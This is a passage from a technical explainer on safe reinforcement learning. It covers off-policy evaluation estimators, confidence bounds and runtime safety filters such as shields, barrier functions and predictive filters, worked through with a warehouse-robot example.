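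The regression is the weak point. If the chosen family of functions can't represent the true future cost, the estimate is biased, and errors from each round carry into the next. For an action missing from the log, the network's output is an extrapolation. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) derives an error bound that engineers can compute from the data, even from one long record of a changing policy. The bound requires the future cost to be a weighted sum of known features. Wang and colleagues object that such estimates may be biased when the cost doesn't have that form, which would centre the interval on the wrong value.

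### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted Q̂ and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Jiang and Li define it backwards from the end of an episode. Written for costs, with ρₜ as the ratio of action probabilities at step t, it is

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · ( cₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) )

Here V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions, and D is zero after the last step. The term in brackets is the difference between the logged outcome and Q̂'s prediction. The engineers average D₁ over all episodes.

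If the action probabilities are known and Q̂ comes from separate data, the estimate is unbiased however bad Q̂ is. A good Q̂ reduces the variance. When engineers have to estimate the action probabilities too, the bias disappears in large samples if either the model of those probabilities or Q̂ has the right form, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

However, Jiang and Li's variance formula shows that the method removes only the noise caused by the old policy's choice of actions. The noise from chance in the outcomes remains, and the weights still multiply it. Almost all the noise in the robot's collision estimate comes from chance in the outcomes, so even with a perfect Q̂, the standard error for the 50% policy stays at about 0.09. The time saved depends only on the robot's actions, so a perfect Q̂ would remove the error in that estimate completely. A large gain in accuracy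 on ordinary rewards therefore needn't carry over to rare accidents.

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas and Brunskill, extended the estimator and often found mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods. A common variant normalises the weights, as weighted importance sampling does. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses this variant alongside model rollouts, fitted Q evaluation and weighted importance sampling. Nobody had recorded how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment, so the study trained a model to imitate the doctors and mixed in a 5% chance of a random action. Mixing in random actions avoids dividing by numbers close to zero, but any error in the imitation also causes errors in the weights.

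### From an estimate to a safety test

Noise can make a dangerous policy look safe, so a decision to deploy must allow for error. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return, where returns run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

The long tail of the importance weights makes it difficult to get a useful lower bound on the return. In one experiment with a simulated car climbing a hill, a weighted return could in theory reach about 2.5 billion, but the largest among 100,000 episodes was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. A tighter bound that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703.

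The team's solution was to cut every weighted return above a ceiling c down to c. Cutting can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the cut returns is also valid for the real ones. If Ȳ is the average of the cut returns, V their sample variance and 1 − δ the confidence level, the bound is

Ȳ − √( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Lowering the ceiling c reduces the last term but discards more of the average. The researchers used a twentieth of the data to choose c and computed the bound from the rest, because the proof requires c to be fixed in advance. Their bound for the car was 0.154, reasonably close to the average of 0.191.

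To use this bound for safety, the evaluator should score each collision-free episode as 1 and every other episode as 0, then compute a lower bound on the probability of a collision-free episode. Cutting weighted collision counts instead would make a policy look safer than it is. Thomas and colleagues prove that the bound holds even when the old policy never took some of the target policy's actions. In effect, behaviour the old policy could never produce counts as failure. The always-fast robot fails the test because its weighted number of safe episodes is almost certainly zero.

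The 20% policy also fails. With 10,000 logged episodes, the lower bound would typically be about 0.94, so the engineers could certify only that at most 6% of episodes end in a collision. The true figure is 0.4%, which is within the warehouse's budget, equivalent to about 0.5%. The test therefore errs on the side of safety, but it keeps the warehouse from using an acceptable policy.

Thomas and colleagues needed even more data in a simulation of online advertising that a company had fitted to real customer records. The new policy raised the expected number of clicks per 20-step episode from 0.0765 to 0.086. They needed 2 million episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was an improvement, and the lower bound on its expected clicks was then only 0.077. With 5 million episodes, the bound was 0.0803.

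Because strict bounds are so loose, engineers often use approximate intervals based on the normal distribution or on bootstrapping. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its intervals contained the true value about as often as stated once the samples were large. When the samples were small and came from a different policy, its intervals did better than the alternatives tested. *PERRY* (Mandyam and Meng, 2025) adds auxiliary data, which may be biased, and corrects for the bias. Its intervals consistently contained the true value across several simulators and a medical dataset, unlike those of earlier methods. But both the normal approximation and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width when the log contains no collisions.

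### What the 95% covers

The confidence level describes how the procedure performs over repeated logs. If the warehouse ran the old policy for another 10,000 episodes, computed a new bound, and repeated this many times, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or below the target policy's true expected return.

This is a weaker statement than "the policy is 95% likely to be safe". If all the policies a company tests are unsafe, up to 5% of them will still pass on average, and every policy that passes will be unsafe. The confidence level is also separate from the share of safe episodes. For example, a test can show with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of episodes end in a collision.

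The statement also depends on the logged episodes being independent, the action probabilities being correct, and the world staying the same after deployment. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vaccine tested on young, healthy people and then given to the elderly. They offer wider bounds that allow for a limited change of this kind, but someone has to choose the limit.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a narrow interval centred above the old policy's value indicates that deployment is safe. This criterion is too lenient if the lower end of the interval is below that value.

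### Choosing a policy and testing it

Engineers usually want to pick the best of many policies, which raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. If they test 20 unsafe policies on separate data, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Picking the policy with the best estimate and reusing the same data to test it has a similar effect, because that estimate is probably high partly by luck.

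Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, build the choice into the guarantee. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalise this to other definitions of harm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

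Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is positive when that policy is unacceptable. For the warehouse, g could be the expected number of collisions minus 0.005. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the log into two parts.
2. It searches the first part for a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
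3. It computes a confidence bound on g from the second part. If the upper bound is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

The probability covers the whole procedure, including the choice of candidate. Returning no solution counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that always did this would meet the requirement but be useless. The guarantee covers only the harm that the user wrote into g.

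The same team tested the approach on insulin dosing in a detailed simulation of a person with type 1 diabetes, where g measured any increase in dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. It found improvements with three to six months of data.

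Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, train a policy on part of the data and compute a bootstrap lower bound on its value from fresh data. If the bound doesn't exceed the old policy's value, they request more data and try again. Fresh data keep each test valid, but the chance of passing an unsafe policy grows with each round. A policy that stayed unsafe through ten rounds, with a 5% chance of passing each time, would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. A team that wants to keep the overall chance to 5% has to divide that 5% among the rounds.

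Splitting the log is also wasteful when the effects are small. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids splitting by adding random noise to the selection, so that no single record has much influence on which policy is selected. The whole dataset can then be used for both selection and testing, with a small correction to the bounds. On data about text-message notifications, the method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as other methods with the same guarantee. It applies to single decisions, but not to sequences like the robot's ten steps.

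### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Another approach is to limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the log. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. Elsewhere, it can choose whatever looks best in a model fitted to the log.

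Suppose the warehouse logs contain only three fast steps within half a metre of a person, and the old policy went fast there 10% of the time. The new policy will also go fast there 10% of the time. In an open aisle with thousands of records, the new policy can differ freely from the old one.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

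ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2SA·2ˢ / δ) ) − predicted improvement

S, the exponent in 2ˢ, is the number of states, A is the number of actions, V is the largest possible size of the return, and 1 / (1 − γ) acts as the horizon length. For a given V, the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, while the amount of data importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with it.

In practice the guarantee is very loose. With ten states, two actions, returns between −1 and 1, a horizon of ten and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1, before subtracting the predicted improvement, would require about 4.4 million records of each freely chosen action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of ten in its experiments. At that threshold, support for the method comes from experiments rather than the proof.

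In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setup and measured the average result in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB beat the competing methods on this measure and on the overall average. A variant that can make a rarely recorded action less common, but never more common, was even safer in most tests, although it has no proof of safety. The variant could stop the robot from going fast at all near a person, which seems desirable, but it could also drop a rarely used emergency stop because of a few misleading records.

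The guarantee is also relative to the old policy. If the old policy hits 20 people in 10,000 passes, a new one that does the same counts as safe. If the return combines speed and collisions, a new policy that hits more people can still count as safe, as long as it saves enough time.

### When the harm is in the tail

Most of these methods estimate an average, which can hide the worst outcomes. Suppose one robot policy causes 20 light bumps in 10,000 passes, each with cost 1, and another causes a single crushing injury with cost 20 in the same number of passes. Their expected costs are equal, but in the worst 0.01% of passes the average cost is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second. The average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

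Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, use importance weights to estimate the whole distribution of returns. Their estimate of the probability that the return G is at most x is

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[Gᵢ ≤ x]

where the last factor is 1 if the logged return is at most x and 0 otherwise. From this curve they can compute the mean, the variance, any quantile or the CVaR. They also build a band around the curve that contains the whole true curve with a chosen probability, so all the resulting bounds hold at once. An engineer can therefore check several risk measures without a further correction for multiple tests.

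The method doesn't need the Markov assumption, and it works even if the log omits part of the state, provided that the recorded action probabilities are correct. But its variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and it can't estimate the size of an accident that never appears in the log. Even running the target policy itself for 10,000 episodes without a severe injury would only rule out severe injury rates above about 0.03% at 95% confidence. For injuries rarer than that, a bound on the tail has to rely on the worst return the engineers consider possible.

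Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, adapt fitted Q evaluation to the same purpose. Their network takes a state, an action and a quantile level such as 0.99, and outputs that quantile of the future return. In each round, the target value is the recorded reward plus a random draw from the distribution the network predicted in the previous round. They prove that this method requires no more samples than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone.

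That result gives limited assurance about safety because its error measure is the distance between the predicted and true distributions, averaged over all quantiles. A large mistake about the worst 0.01% of outcomes may barely change that average. The method also depends on the Markov assumption, unlike that of Chandak and colleagues.

### How the estimators compare

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a common test for these methods. The researchers assembled simulated control tasks with 10 to 96 policies each and ran every policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value. One group of tasks had broad data and target policies similar to those in the log. The other group had more realistic data, including human demonstrations and narrow recordings of experts.

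No method came close to perfect accuracy. The correlation between the policies' estimated and true rankings was 0.69 with the favourable data and 0.25 with the realistic data. Learned models and fitted Q evaluation clearly beat importance sampling on the favourable tasks. On the realistic tasks, a version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. In mazes navigated by a four-legged robot, only importance sampling had a correlation consistently above zero.

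When one of the learned models did badly on a favourable task, it gave all the policies similar values. Fitted Q evaluation's failures on the favourable tasks were more dangerous for a safety check because it severely overestimated poor policies.

DOPE probably understates how accurate importance sampling can be, because Fu and colleagues withheld the old policy's action probabilities and used estimates instead. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and reports more accurate results for importance sampling and doubly robust estimation. Online shops and music services can often record these probabilities, but a log of human drivers won't contain them.

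Newer comparisons have kept much of DOPE's design. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which introduces an evaluation method based on generated episodes, uses ten target policies per task from the same family of benchmarks. It scores estimators by their error, their ranking of the policies, and their regret, which is the gap in value between the best available policy and the one the estimator would pick. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that estimating a policy's value and selecting the best policy are different objectives. The warehouse needs the value, because an estimator could rank its three new policies perfectly and still be wrong about whether each one stays within the collision budget.

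### Effective sample size as a warning sign

People who use importance sampling often report an effective sample size, computed from the weights in the log:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single episode dominates. Dutta, Liu and Tang argued in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that people read too much into this number. It approximates the precision of weighted importance sampling but ignores how much the outcomes vary. For the 20% robot policy, it is about 3,500. But for counting collisions with ordinary importance sampling, the log gives only the precision of about 1,900 episodes, because collisions happen in episodes with fast steps, which have larger weights.

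In the robot example, the formula also fails in a way that matters more for safety, by overstating how many episodes the log is worth. For the 50% policy, the log is in theory worth less than one episode, but the formula would typically give about 20. In roughly a quarter of such logs, the result rises to around 90 because the most informative episodes, those with six or more fast steps, are missing.

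Dutta and colleagues also point out that the measure doesn't apply to fitted Q evaluation or other direct methods, whose errors have different causes. For example, the always-fast policy's importance weights are almost certainly all zero, but a simple model can estimate its risk fairly well. They recommend reporting the width of a confidence interval instead, and using simulations to check how often such intervals contain the true value. Those simulations need to include accidents as rare as the ones the engineers want to rule out.

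## Enforcing constraints while the system runs

Offline estimates of rare accidents are often too imprecise to show whether a policy is safe. A safety filter can prevent some of those accidents without estimating how often the policy would cause them, but it must predict at every step whether the system can still avoid harm.

### One cycle of a filter

To show how this works, the warehouse example needs the physics of stopping in place of a fixed collision risk. Suppose "fast" means 2 m/s, the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s², and 0.2 s pass between a command to brake and its effect. The person stands still. The filter runs ten times a second, and each cycle has four steps:

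1. The filter reads the state, which here is the robot's speed and its distance from the person.
2. It receives the action the policy proposes, such as "continue at 2 m/s".
3. It predicts the result and checks whether the robot could still stop in time afterwards.
4. If so, it passes the action to the motors unchanged. If not, it sends another action, such as "brake".

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) defines the filter as a function u = π_s(x, u_d), where x is the state, u_d is the desired action and u is the action the system carries out. The filter needs only the desired action from the policy, so it works with any policy, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

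At 2 m/s, the robot covers 0.4 m during the delay and another 2² / (2 · 2) = 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. It also covers 0.2 m before the next check. The filter can therefore allow another tenth of a second at full speed only if the person is at least 1.6 m away.

### Safe sets and looking ahead

A filter that checked only for contact would let the robot continue at full speed half a metre from the person, even though a collision is already unavoidable. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no limit now can still make a later failure unavoidable. The paper proposes extending safety filters to chatbots, and gives an example in which the filter changes a reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

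Filters therefore work with a safe set, which contains only states from which the system can stay within its limits indefinitely. Control engineers call such a set control invariant because, from every state in it, at least one permitted action keeps the system in the set. If the system starts in the set and the filter always picks such an action, the system never leaves.

For the robot, a state with speed v and distance d is safe if

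d ≥ 0.2v + v² / 4

It needs 0.45 m at 1 m/s and 1.4 m at 2 m/s. More complicated systems have no such simple formula, and the main types of filter differ in how they find or represent the safe set.

### Shields

A shield starts from a model with a finite number of states and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For example, the rule G ¬collision means "a collision never happens". Rules can also involve timing, such as "after an emergency stop, wait three steps". Software turns a timing rule into a small automaton that counts the steps, and adds the count to the state.

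Suppose the aisle consists of cells and the robot's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the robot can change its speed by at most one, and then it moves that many cells. The algorithm first marks every collision state as unsafe. It then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action leads to a marked state:

- The first pass marks speed 2 or 3 at one cell from the person, and speed 3 at two cells. Even the hardest braking doesn't prevent a collision on the next move.
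- The second pass marks speed 3 at three cells. The hardest braking takes the robot to one cell away at speed 2, which the first pass marked.
- The third pass adds nothing, so the algorithm stops.

The shield allows any action that leads to an unmarked state. At four cells and speed 3, the robot must brake, but at ten cells it can take any action.

If the person can move too, the algorithm treats the person as an opponent in a game. It marks a state if, whatever the robot does, the person has a move that leads to a marked state. The unmarked states form the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and the best methods can handle billions of states. But each added feature multiplies the number of states, so engineers leave out features that don't affect safety.

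Worst-case reasoning can rule out every action, for instance if the brakes in the model can fail at any moment. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if taking it keeps the lowest achievable probability of an accident within the next h steps at or below ε. The limit applies to each action separately, so the total risk can exceed ε. In the earlier version of the example, a fast step had a collision risk of 0.002. With ε = 0.005 and a ten-step horizon, the shield allows a fast step because the robot could go slow from then on. It allows the next fast step for the same reason, so the always-fast policy still has a 1.98% risk. A stricter shield would count the risks the robot has already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

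### Reachability and barrier functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends the backward calculation to continuous states. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the person. In discrete time, the method computes a value V that satisfies

V(x) = min { m(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }

where f gives the next state and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a step by the person. V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it reacts as well as possible while the disturbances are as bad as possible. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. For the robot at 2 m/s and 2.4 m from a person standing still, V is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0 m.

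This gives the largest possible safe set under the assumed dynamics, up to the resolution of the calculation, so the filter intervenes as little as possible. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for distance and speed, but a trillion for a system with six state variables. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six dimensions. Neural networks can approximate V in larger systems, but the approximation has no guarantee.

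A control barrier function avoids the grid. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_d‖²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there. This lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero, so the system can approach the edge without crossing it.

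Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the person, so h = d − 0.5, and the filter sets the speed u directly. With α(h) = h, the constraint becomes u ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may go at 2 m/s until it is 2.5 m away, then must slow to 1 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m.

The problem is a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints, which computers solve very quickly. For a single constraint, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit solution. If the policy's action satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction that makes the two sides of the constraint equal.

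Finding a valid h and α is the hard part. To follow the limit u = d − 0.5, the robot must slow at a rate numerically equal to its current speed. At 2 m/s that is 2 m/s², the most its brakes can provide, ignoring the delay. With α(h) = 2h, the robot could stay at full speed until d = 1.5 m, but would then have to slow at 4 m/s², which it can't do. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, note that no general automatic method exists for constructing a barrier function. The barrier functions engineers do find usually cover only part of the largest safe set.

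### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a large safe set in advance. At each step it looks for a plan that starts as close as possible to the policy's action and ends somewhere safe:

choose u₀, …, u_T₋₁ to minimise ‖u₀ − u_d‖²
subject to x₀ = the current state, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), all limits hold along the way, and x_T ∈ S_f

S_f is a small set of states in which a simple controller can keep the system safe forever. For the warehouse robot, it can be the set of states in which the robot is standing still. The system carries out only the first planned action, and the filter plans again at the next step.

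If the model is exact and a valid plan exists at the start, one will exist at every later step. After the first action, the rest of the old plan still leads to S_f, and the simple controller can supply the extra step at the end. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem over T steps in real time, which is much harder for nonlinear systems than for linear ones.

Model predictive shielding saves most of this effort by choosing the escape in advance. It simulates the policy for one interval, then a backup policy. If the simulated run stays within the limits and reaches S_f, the policy continues. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The robot's 1.6 m rule is this kind of filter, with braking as the backup policy.

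The fixed switching time can make such filters too cautious. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three designs in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. A simulated robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to retreat into a side pocket. One filter used a barrier function built from the backup policy, and another used model predictive shielding. The third, called gatekeeper, searched for the longest time the robot could follow its own policy and still escape afterwards.

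| Filter | Steps on which the robot followed its own policy | Reached the goal | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms with parallel computing |

These averages cover only five trials, but the reason for the difference is clear. The first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then left, since a later escape was still possible. However, gatekeeper must rely on longer predictions. Its candidate plans in the hallway could extend 22 seconds ahead, compared with about 12 for model predictive shielding.

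### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees depend on the filter having an accurate model of the dynamics, or at least a valid bound on the model's error. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². It now needs 0.4 + 2² / (2 · 1) = 2.4 m to stop. The filter still uses 2 m/s², so it lets the robot continue at full speed until the person is 1.4 m away. The robot then hits the person at about 1.4 m/s, even though the filter carried out every check correctly.

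| Actual braking | Distance needed to stop from 2 m/s | Speed at impact if the brake command comes at 1.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.4 m | No impact |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.73 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 2.4 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.4 m | 1.7 m/s |

The usual remedy is a robust filter, which uses the worst dynamics the engineers consider possible. If they assume a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot is safe on the wet floor but keeps an unnecessary extra metre on a dry one. The worst case also has to include people's movements. If the person might walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they could cover 1.8 m in the 1.2 s the robot takes to stop on a dry floor, so the robot needs 3.2 m of clearance.

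The filter also needs correct state estimates. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m, the filter has to subtract 0.3 m from every reading. A shield can keep the system out of a state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a camera recognises a person. If the policy and the filter share that camera, a single fault can make both fail.

Even a sound bound on sensor error may not help if the filter uses it badly. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested two designs on small drones with unreliable satellite positioning. Both used the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. One filtered the policy's actions with a one-step barrier condition and did not measurably improve safety. The other fed the worst-case positions to the policy, which cut near midair collisions by 90%. According to the paper, the policy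 had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, and the one-step filter overrode those manoeuvres. However, the policy had already been trained to avoid collisions, and giving cautious inputs to a policy without that training would not guarantee safety.

A third requirement is a safe fallback. Braking works for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) puts a filter around a fixed cruise-control policy and uses emergency braking as the fallback. It cautions that its example run doesn't show that the fallback preserves safety. Filters also need a plan for states outside the safe set, where their guarantee no longer applies. Common choices are a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the lowest risk.

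Finally, the calculation has to finish in time. In the cruise-control experiments, the policy and filter together took about 2 ms per step on average, but this was measured on one computer, not on a car's own hardware. The average also isn't enough, because one late result can cause an accident. At 2 m/s, a 0.1 s delay uses up 0.2 m of stopping distance.

### Filters with learned dynamics

A filter can also use a learned model, as long as it allows for the model's uncertainty. The most common tool is the Gaussian process, which predicts both a value and a standard deviation at every point. The engineers first choose a kernel k(z, z′), a function that states how strongly the values at two points should be related. If K contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points, k* those between the data and a new point z, y the measurements and σₙ² the variance of the measurement noise, the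 prediction and its variance are

μ(z) = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k*

Far from the data, k* is close to zero and the variance is large. The filter assumes that the true dynamics lie within β standard deviations of the prediction and uses the worst case in that range. If the model predicts braking of 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25, and β is 2, the filter assumes braking of 1.5 m/s² and leaves 1.73 m for stopping.

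Zhao, He and Liu (2022) build such a filter in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*. They use a safety index φ, which is negative in safe states and rises with danger. In its simplest form, φ = d_min − d + k · (closing speed), where k here is a constant time. With d_min = 0.5 m and k = 1 s, φ is negative exactly when the closing speed is below d − 0.5, as in the barrier example. The filter allows an action only if

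φ(μ) + L · β · σ < max { φ(x) − η, 0 }

where μ and σ are the prediction and uncertainty for the next state, L is the steepest rate at which φ can change, and η is a small positive number. The second term on the left is a penalty for uncertainty. With too little data, it could be so large that no action passes. The study therefore gives rules for collecting data on a fine enough grid of states, and proves that a safe action then exists everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes noise-free measurements, deterministic dynamics, and some available action in every state that improves the closing speed. In simulation, the filter allowed almost no violations.

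Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine a Gaussian process with a backup policy. Their shield lets the learned policy act if, with probability at least 1 − εₜ, the backup could then return the system to a known safe set within N steps. Otherwise, the backup takes over. They prove that the chance of any violation over a run is at most the sum of the εₜ.

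Because these risks add up, each one must be very small in a long run. A robot that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so keeping the total risk below 1% limits the risk at each check to about one in 29 million. The method also requires a known safe set and backup controller, disturbances with a known limit, and smooth dynamics. To predict several steps ahead, it approximates the uncertainty at each step by a bell curve with the right mean and variance. This is reasonable for typical outcomes, but least reliable for events far in the tail, such as those with a one-in-29-million chance.

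The value of β is an even weaker point. A Gaussian process's variance depends on the chosen kernel and where the data are, but not on the measured values y. If the kernel is wrong, surprising measurements therefore don't widen the uncertainty unless the engineers refit the kernel. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a model of hilly ground that has a gap in its data. With unsuitable kernel settings, the model was both wrong and overconfident.

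In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) studied SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on the real machine and try only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. The theory specifies how large β, which sets the width of the confidence bounds, must be. As far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced it with a rule of thumb, usually β = 2. The safety proof then no longer applies, and their experiments show that the true function can leave the supposed safe range even in fairly easy cases.

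The correct formula doesn't fully solve this, because it requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies no way to derive that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. It found that a limit set too low easily leads to violations, while one set far too high can leave the algorithm with no new settings it is allowed to try.

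Fiedler and colleagues propose using a Lipschitz bound instead, which limits how steeply the function can change. Suppose a test at one spot in the warehouse gives braking of 2 m/s², accurate to within 0.1, and braking can't change by more than 0.5 m/s² per metre of floor. One metre away, braking must then be at least 1.4 m/s². Engineers can often get such a bound from physics or detailed simulations, but it can still be wrong. This one would fail at the edge of a puddle, where braking changes more sharply than the bound allows.

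### Unwanted side effects

A filter can keep a system safe and still stop it from doing its job. Suppose the robot's destination is directly behind the person, and its policy always steers it straight toward the destination. At the edge of the safe set, the smallest change that avoids a collision is to cancel the forward motion, so the robot stops and stays there.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse such points, which they call undesired equilibria, in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. With a standard barrier-function filter, these points occur only on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the original controller would produce. Some are saddle points, where almost any small deviation carries the system away, perhaps around the obstacle. Others are stable and trap any system that starts close enough.

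For a system with two state variables and one bounded obstacle, they prove under mild conditions that the saddle points outnumber the stable traps by exactly one. The system therefore always has at least one undesired equilibrium, and in the best case the only one is a saddle point. They also construct a non-convex obstacle that creates a stable trap under every stabilising controller.

The filter can also produce limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same loop forever. In one three-dimensional example, the system circles on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle. In other cases, the state grows without limit while remaining formally safe.

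Engineers can avoid some of these problems by making α steeper. A steep enough α rules out limit cycles in systems with two state variables, and keeps the state bounded if the safe set has a bounded edge. But it doesn't remove undesired equilibria, whose positions don't depend on α. A steeper α also makes the filter correct later and harder, and the analysis doesn't limit how strong these corrections can be. The robot's brakes already can't deliver the corrections required when α(h) = 2h.

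Another option is to design the controller and the filter together. Chen, Mestres and colleagues adjust both, using simulated runs to reward progress towards the goal. In their obstacle-avoidance examples, this removed stable traps while preserving the safe set. So far, the method covers only linear systems with linear controllers.

### Whether filtering costs performance

Many researchers have assumed that a filter also makes a learning system worse at its task. Oh and colleagues prove that this needn't be so in the long run. Their result concerns a perfect filter, which has two properties:

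- Whatever the policy proposes, the action the filter passes on keeps the system in the largest possible safe set.
- If the proposed action already does this, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The policy trains with the filter in place, as part of its environment. The filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged and corrects the actions of any other policy so that it becomes safe. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best result any safe policy can achieve, and a learning algorithm that normally converges to the best policy will still do so.

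The comparison is only with other safe policies. In the original warehouse example, the only safe policy is to go slow at every step, so a perfect filter would lose all the time saved by going fast. In the drone experiments in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that allowed no risk similarly forced a delivery drone to take a long detour and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield.

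The policy also has to train with the filter it will use later. Otherwise it may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which can make the system switch back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes, either.

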